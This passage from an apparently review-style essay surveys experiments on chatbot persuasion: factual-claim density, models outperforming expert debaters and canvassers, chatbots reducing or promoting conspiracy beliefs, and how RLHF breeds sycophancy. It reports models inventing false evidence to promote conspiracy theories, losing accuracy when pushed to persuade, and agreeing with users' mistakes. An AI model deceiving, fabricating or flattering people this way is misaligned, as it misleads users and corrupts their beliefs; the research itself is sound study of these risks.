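The researchers tried eight prompts, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and to draw out the listener's views first. The models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. They were less persuasive when told to appeal to moral values or draw people out than when simply told to be as persuasive as they could.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (plausible range 0.23 to 0.38).

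The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise, a difference of about 15. At the average rate, those extra claims would be worth

15 × 0.30 = 4.5 pp,

or between about 3.5 and 5.7 pp using the ends of the range. That is roughly half the average effect of a whole conversation.

Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the study's conditions, which were combinations of model, training, prompt and personal data. Among commercial models, it accounted for 75%. These percentages describe differences between the averages of large groups, not why one person changes their mind and another, talking to the same chatbot, does not.

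The 0.30 figure also doesn't prove that extra claims cause extra persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make replies longer, more confident or better organised. Any of those changes could explain some of the persuasion. A better experiment would vary only the number of claims. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) partly separates the effect of facts from that of length. Compared with the standard chatbot, one told to argue without facts reduced conspiracy beliefs much less, but one that wrote replies half as long reduced them about as much.

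### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down model

If the volume of information makes chatbots persuasive, they should be more persuasive than people who argue well but can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the opinion experiments, the models used the facts prompt from the 2025 study, and everyone argued about the same ten British policy positions.

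The human persuaders had considerable help. The researchers ran a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive tenth of 1,154 crowd workers. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the positions, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each expert group could win £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (pp) | Model's lead (pp) |
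|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved opinions by about 13 percentage points. In the experiments with crowd workers and debaters, no individual was reliably better than the models' average, and the best person moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points. For coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the model would have written at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages and used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been chance.

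The researchers then slowed the model to about a debater's pace. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The slowed model had to wait about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of −1.7 to +1.6), and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

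This is better evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the researchers deliberately limited how much the model could say. But they cut length, speed and claims together, and the effect per claim doesn't appear to be constant. With 25 fewer claims, the model's effect fell by 4.2 pp, or 0.17 pp per claim, a little over half the 2025 rate. Each further claim may add less once a conversation contains many of them. The slowed model also made far more claims than the debaters it tied with. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies about 4.6 per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the slowed model's seven extra claims should have put it two points ahead. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, and the full-speed model won because it made so many more claims.

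Everyone in these experiments had to type, and the platform blocked pasting, so a debater couldn't use prepared text. The result may not carry over to speech, where a model can't deliver 300 words in a second. The human persuaders were also talking to strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might do better.

### From opinions to actions

In the last experiment, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the model raised the average donation by 21.3p, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6p.

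When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, most of these effects had disappeared. Five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also been paid to take part in the original conversations. When a chatbot argued covertly during ordinary use, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), it barely changed people's views.

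Facts seem to matter less for actions than for opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in another. In the second study, prompting the model to use facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions of the petition but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Across conditions, the effect on opinions didn't predict the effect on signing.

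Part of the explanation may be that the conversations changed the opinions of some people and the actions of others. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. A chatbot can therefore prompt a lot of political activity without changing many beliefs, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of belief distortion.

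### Newer models and the facts prompt

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The two issues, both American, were a $15 minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. They measured how many people ended up agreeing with the position the chatbot argued for, so their figures can't be compared directly with shifts on a 0–100 scale.

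The chatbots raised support more than real campaign videos did. On college fees, they raised it by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, they raised it by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The 5.9 estimate comes from an earlier study, because a technical fault left the video blank in this one. The comparison favours the chatbots, since the videos lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation ran to seven turns. But it still reflects a real difference between the two formats, as long as people are willing to have the conversation.

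Claude models were the most persuasive overall in both of the study's experiments, and Grok was generally the least. The facts prompt, copied from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, gave no overall advantage. Its effect in the second experiment depended on the model:

| Model | Plain prompt (pp) | Facts prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
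| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The drop for GPT models is probably real. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with the facts prompt in the first experiment, where its effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations were more persuasive when the model urged the person to do something, such as call a state representative, but a model may simply suggest this more often to people who are already changing their minds.

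Chen and colleagues covered only two issues and rated conversations for their use of evidence instead of counting claims, but their results still weigh against any general rule that more facts mean more persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the same prompt with a later model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and saw support for the assigned policy rise by 12.6 points. They tried no other prompt, so we can't tell whether a plain one would have worked better. They also had no group without a persuasive conversation, and they chose 60 issues on which people's views had previously shifted by a relatively large amount.

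### An experiment in which conversation added nothing

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller effects and no clear benefit from conversation. In May 2024, the researchers had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans, half on immigration and half on teachers' political views in the classroom. People received a generic message, a message tailored to their background, a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case, or a six-turn "motivational interview" in which it asked questions and introduced no new arguments. Most of these approaches changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on immigration attitudes.

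The two studies' findings on tailoring are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues found a benefit of 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to show up in the American study by Argyle and colleagues, which could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more.

The disagreement about conversation is more serious, because a gain of 2.9 or 3.6 pp should have shown up. The best explanation is probably that the models made similar arguments in every condition. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same because they wanted to isolate the effect of taking part in a discussion. If conversation persuades mainly by letting the model add facts, holding the arguments constant removes most of its advantage. The motivational interview's poor results fit this explanation, as do the weak results of the similar "draw people out first" prompt in the British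 study.

Time probably contributed, since the American participants spent between a few seconds and a few minutes on the material, compared with an average of nine minutes in Britain. The size of the basic effect also matters. If conversation increases a message's effect by 41% to 52%, it would add only 1 to 2 percentage points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, and Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed a difference that small.

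Argyle and colleagues' choice of audience doesn't explain their small effects. Their participants with firm views all heard opposing arguments, but in the British study people who initially disagreed moved further than average (15.2 pp, compared with 9.4). The small effects may be partly due to the questions. Argyle and colleagues averaged answers to three broad questions, such as how many immigrants the country should admit, and a few arguments may shift a broad attitude less than an opinion on one specific policy. Researchers could separate the effect of conversation from that of the number of facts by giving people the same facts in a message and in a conversation, then varying the number in each.

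### The cost in accuracy

The facts prompt made the models in the 2025 study more persuasive, but it also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

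The drop understates the change, because the facts prompt also increased the number of claims. Taking 25 claims with the prompt and 10 without it:

| GPT-4o, March 2025, approximate claims per conversation | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts prompt | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Other prompts | 7.8 | 2.2 |

Someone talking to the fact-giving version heard about twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones.

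Training showed a similar pattern. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Picking the most persuasive draft replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who started out opposed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

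The false claims appear to be a by-product of pushing models to give more information. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up facts, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts in general. That test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so both groups saw nearly the same amount of false information. The comparison across all conditions is more convincing. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts for an assigned side may run out of accurate ones and start making them up.

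If so, the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training open models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by nearly 5 points without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 contest with human experts, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Telling a model to be truthful doesn't always prevent inaccurate claims. Nature Asia (2025) describes a companion study of election chatbots in three countries, in which models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country. Vargiu and Nai, two political scientists commenting on the study, point out that this imbalance can occur even when the instructions demand honesty, because models' knowledge varies by subject.

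A false claim can mislead people even if being false doesn't make it more persuasive. In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

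## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Conspiracy theories are better than policy questions for testing whether chatbots persuade people more easily of true claims than of false ones, because most popular conspiracy theories are false. Researchers can have the same model argue for a theory with some people and against it with others. If people change their beliefs more when the model argues for the truth, truth has an advantage, and easier persuasion might leave people better informed on balance.

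### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as for certainty or control, and that evidence therefore does little to change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely heard a good answer to their own reasons. Someone may know dozens of supposed facts about the 9/11 attacks, and a general leaflet won't address most of them.

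The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis covered only those who rated it at 50 or above. The model received each person's reasons and rating, then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to it about firefighters, American healthcare, or whether dogs are better than cats, and both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

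Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of people's starting belief. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory finished below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the belief was returning. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

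The conversations worked less well on people who gave their theory the highest importance rating, moving them by 5.8 points (plausible range 0.3 to 11.4).

These changes count as corrections only if the model was right. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations as true and the other as misleading. A few people (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't clearly fall, although the model had the same instruction to argue against it. This group was too small to conclude more than that.

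In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The figures above come from the original analysis. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding looks sound, though some of the exact numbers may change.

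### Vaccines, climate and other contested subjects

Chatbots have changed beliefs about contested science less, and often only briefly. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* (Hornsey, Smith and colleagues, 2025), 743 vaccine sceptics either had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT or received a fact sheet. The conversation reduced confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%. Neither had a clear effect on broader scepticism about vaccines, and the effect on intention to refuse had weakened a month later.

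The results on climate were weaker still. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (Hornsey and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 949 and 333 people. ChatGPT's effects on scepticism were small, differed between the experiments and did not last. Extending the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference.

One likely reason is that many people's reservations about climate change aren't factual mistakes. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people for their main reservation. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worry about the economic effects of climate policies (8%). A chatbot can answer a claim about natural causes with evidence, but facts may do little for someone who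 feels overwhelmed.

Trust probably matters too. ChatGPT had little effect on vaccine sceptics who mistrusted institutions, and in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, people with more trust in institutions and in AI changed their minds more. If this pattern holds, chatbots will be least able to correct the people whom health authorities already struggle to reach.

Even a fall of a few per cent is respectable by the standards of the field. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion of a review of 75 studies, in which corrections of scientific misinformation had an average effect of only 0.11 SD, not clearly different from zero. But nobody in this debate expects corrections to change people's views dramatically.

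Chatbots can also affect what people do. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou et al., 2025) randomly assigned 180 Chinese school classes, with 2,671 parents, to two weeks with a vaccine chatbot or to usual care. Of the parents with the chatbot, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. They were also more likely to discuss the vaccine with a health professional (49.1% compared with 17.6%), so those conversations may explain part of the difference.

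A 2026 review by Hornsey and colleagues, *Using conversational AI to reduce science skepticism*, concludes that fears of ChatGPT acting as a "bullshit generator" had not come true for much-discussed scientific issues. Models may correct false beliefs less reliably on obscure subjects, where they fabricate more.

### Whether it matters that the partner is an AI

People might accept correction from a chatbot because it seems impartial, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that their partner was an "expert". Of those, 45% later clearly described it as a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The label had no detectable effect on how much people's beliefs changed. Belief in conspiracy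 theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

The facts therefore seem to account for most of the persuasion, as Costello and colleagues also found when they compared eight versions of the dialogue in *Just the Facts*. But when the subject is health, it can matter whether people think they are talking to an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people with negative views of the COVID vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID conspiracy theory each of them believed. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

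Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade in general. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people had grown warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Some evidence suggests that a model's reputation matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which people led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise.

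Neither experiment suggests that correction depends on people knowing they are talking to a machine. A dishonest operator could therefore hide that fact without losing influence, and could even gain some.

### When the model argues for the false side

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, that compared AI persuasion for and against conspiracy theories. Each person named a theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Because everyone started out uncertain, the two groups contained similar people, as they would not have if the study had compared believers with sceptics. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing for a theory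 nearly always meant arguing for something false.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which was also allowed to invent evidence, and the results were similar. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Despite its safeguards, the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers asked it to.

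None of the experiments included a group that talked about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier studies in which such conversations barely changed beliefs. Leaving out that group makes the size of each effect a little less certain, but it doesn't explain why belief rose in one group and fell in the other.

People also rated the misleading model more highly. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against. People thought the misleading model had stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative. This is understandable, since they had chosen a theory they half believed and the model took their side. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, they reported higher ratings for the model that argued against the theory, and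 they don't explain the reversal. It may reflect the newer models in the last experiment or a mistake in labelling the groups. The preference for the misleading model is therefore well supported only for GPT-4o.

### Instructing the model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued.

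| GPT-4o | Free to invent evidence | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Clearly false claims when arguing for | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Clearly false claims when arguing against | 4.5% | 4.0% |

A single instruction not to make false claims removed about two thirds of the model's misleading effect and reduced its corrective effect only slightly. The model made far fewer false claims after this instruction, so it evidently had usable information about which of its claims were false.

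Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't do as it was told. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it made no attempt to, and it often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.6, the other 85.2% must have raised belief by about

(4.6 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.9 points.

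The effect shrank by 7.3 points. About 4 of those points came from weaker persuasion, and a little over 3 came from the model abandoning its side. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the refusals, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

It is less clear why the arguments became weaker. In the second experiment, even the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, so false claims can't have been essential. The model could still mislead people with true facts chosen to suggest a false conclusion. Perhaps the instruction also made it more cautious or balanced, which reduced persuasion more than removing the falsehoods did. The researchers also recruited separately for the second and third experiments, and participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average, so the comparison between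 the two experiments isn't randomised.

The fourth experiment tested whether more capable models would refuse without such an instruction. The researchers gave 1,272 people one of four leading models with its normal safeguards and, as before, gave the models permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually did what the researchers asked:

| Model | Rise when arguing for (points) | Fall when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
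|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote the theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear the case for them, and only 3.6% of the model's claims on that side were false.

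A company can build a very capable model that resists this kind of request, as GPT-5.2 shows, but the results for the other three models show that greater capability doesn't guarantee this resistance. An instruction to be accurate also doesn't protect anyone from an operator who wants to mislead, because the operator writes the instructions.

### Correcting a belief minutes after creating it

Kidd and Birhane predicted that beliefs people pick up from a model would be hard to correct. The 2026 experiments tested this because they were ethically required to correct the false claims participants had heard. After the conversation, every participant who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read that the AI might have lied to them and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it one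 by one.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. A new belief from a chatbot can be corrected, so the strong version of Kidd and Birhane's prediction is wrong in these conditions.

The results are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that a wrong first answer makes people give less weight to later evidence. People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 12.9 below in the second. Those who heard the false case and then the correction ended up about 6 and 10 points closer to the theory than that group. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the correction focused on the model's particular falsehoods and so the two groups didn't hear the same evidence.

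The debriefing also came within minutes, before people could repeat the claim to friends, meet it again elsewhere or come to rely on it, any of which could make a belief harder to shift. The researchers did not measure beliefs weeks later, so the false belief might have returned once people forgot the correction. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the rebuttal from that of learning that the model had lied, which is a strong reason to discount everything it said. Outside an experiment, people who pick up a falsehood from a chatbot are seldom told that it misled them, let alone given a point-by-point rebuttal based on their conversation.

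Delaying the debriefing for a month would be a much better test of how long these beliefs last, but it would leave people misinformed in the meantime. Researchers could reduce the harm by using trivial falsehoods, though people may give those up more easily than a theory that matters to them.

### Average belief, large shifts and public posts

When models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage in average belief. Costello and colleagues think this is because people can't check a model's claims during a conversation, so apparent facts persuade whether or not they are true. But in the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, students accepted true claims more readily than false ones, even without feedback. That may be because people can partly work out answers to questions about probability or logic, whereas few can judge a claim about a secret government programme from what they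 already know.

Large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first of the 2026 experiments, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it. This could be an advantage for truth, because one good piece of evidence can refute a theory, but establishing one takes much more.

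The rating scale probably explains part of the gap. People started at 55 on average, and more of them started near the top of the permitted range than near the bottom. Someone who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but can rise by at most 30. A fairer comparison would count how many people moved a given fraction of the distance available to them.

The clearest advantage was in what people would share. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. After a model argued for the theory, the share who would probably post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with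 Gemini, but each of these increases could be due to chance. Among conversations in which the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguing for it.

Belief alone can't explain this difference, because it was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading something false could damage their reputation. The posts were never published, so the experiment measured stated intentions to share, but these have predicted real sharing reasonably well in other studies.

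If people behave the same way outside the laboratory, their caution would slow the spread of a falsehood from person to person, but it would do less against a chatbot that talks to each of them separately. Many people could become more inclined to believe a false theory without posting about it, and researchers monitoring only social media would miss most of the change.

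## Chatbots that agree with the user

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue, but in ordinary use it often takes the user's side. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot, "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" The chatbot will probably agree, and it will probably also agree with someone who asks whether movies are getting shorter.

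Sycophancy in chatbots takes several forms. A model may agree with a false statement, praise a weak idea, approve of something the user shouldn't have done, or mention only the evidence that fits the user's view. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, and a model can be sycophantic without stating anything false.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how raters' preference for agreement gets into a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training, developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before.

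In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in 80%. If agreeing answers score high enough to get twice the weight of correcting ones, the share that agree becomes

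(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33%.

If answers that correct the user got twice the weight instead, the share that agree would fall to 11%. The change is much smaller when a model already gives the correct answer a probability near 100%. If it agreed with the user only 1% of the time before training, doubling the weight of agreement would raise that to about 2%.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had the model write several drafts and picked the highest-scoring one, its answers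 became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on approval therefore rewards agreement often enough to matter, though not on every question.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Companies can make the problem worse by relying heavily on users' immediate reactions, which is how OpenAI explained a lapse in ChatGPT's behaviour in 2025.

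### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a problem with how a model picks examples. When a user tells a sycophantic chatbot their guess about the world, it returns examples that would be typical if the guess were right, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. An unbiased chatbot would return examples from the world regardless of the guess, and the user would get closer to the truth as they saw more of them.

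The derivation is easiest to follow with a coin. Suppose it lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and users start out 70% sure that it favours heads.

1. Each user names one of the two hypotheses, with a probability equal to their belief in it. So 70% of users say that the coin favours heads, and 30% say tails.
2. The chatbot returns a toss from the coin the user named, whatever the real coin is like. The chance of heads is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.
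3. The user updates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. After heads, belief that the coin favours heads rises to 0.42 / 0.54 = 78%. After tails, it falls to 0.28 / 0.46 = 61%.
4. The average belief across users is now 0.54 × 78% + 0.46 × 61% = 70%, exactly where it started.

The calculation doesn't involve the real coin, so the average stays at 70% however long people chat. But each user keeps receiving tosses that fit their own guess, so eventually about 70 users in 100 are nearly certain the coin favours heads, and the other 30 are nearly certain it favours tails. If it favours tails, most users have become nearly certain of something false without learning anything about the coin.

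The fixed average depends on the assumption in step 1. If every user named the hypothesis they thought more likely, the average would rise to 71% after a single toss. Individual users would still grow more certain, which is the more important result. This happens even to unbiased users, whose only mistake is about where the examples come from.

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths had 557 participants play a game in which they tried to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then guessed and rated their confidence twice more, each time after a chatbot (GPT-5.1) had shown them a new set. If someone guessed "goes up by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, while one instructed to contradict it might show 2-8-14,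 which also fits the true rule.

| How the chatbot chose number sets | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

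People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, though the comparison wasn't one of Batista and Griffiths's main predictions. Other comparisons of discovery rates are weaker. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples could easily be due to chance, and the default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Batista and Griffiths also call the default and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent, but they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's discovery rate. The results on confidence are clearer. People with the default or confirming chatbot became more confident, while people with the contradicting one became much less confident.

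More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If people who felt lost were more likely to quit, the random group's success rate is too high. But even if 16.1% also gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 25%.

The experiment also leaves open whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic. The set 8-10-12 is an obvious way to continue 2-4-6, and a chatbot might choose it whatever the user had guessed. In that case, the user would be just as misled, but making the chatbot less agreeable wouldn't help. Researchers could check whether the default chatbot's examples change when the user's guess changes.

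### How agreement can build to certainty

Two new sets of numbers can only do so much. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
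2. The chatbot collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates with Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

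Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood.

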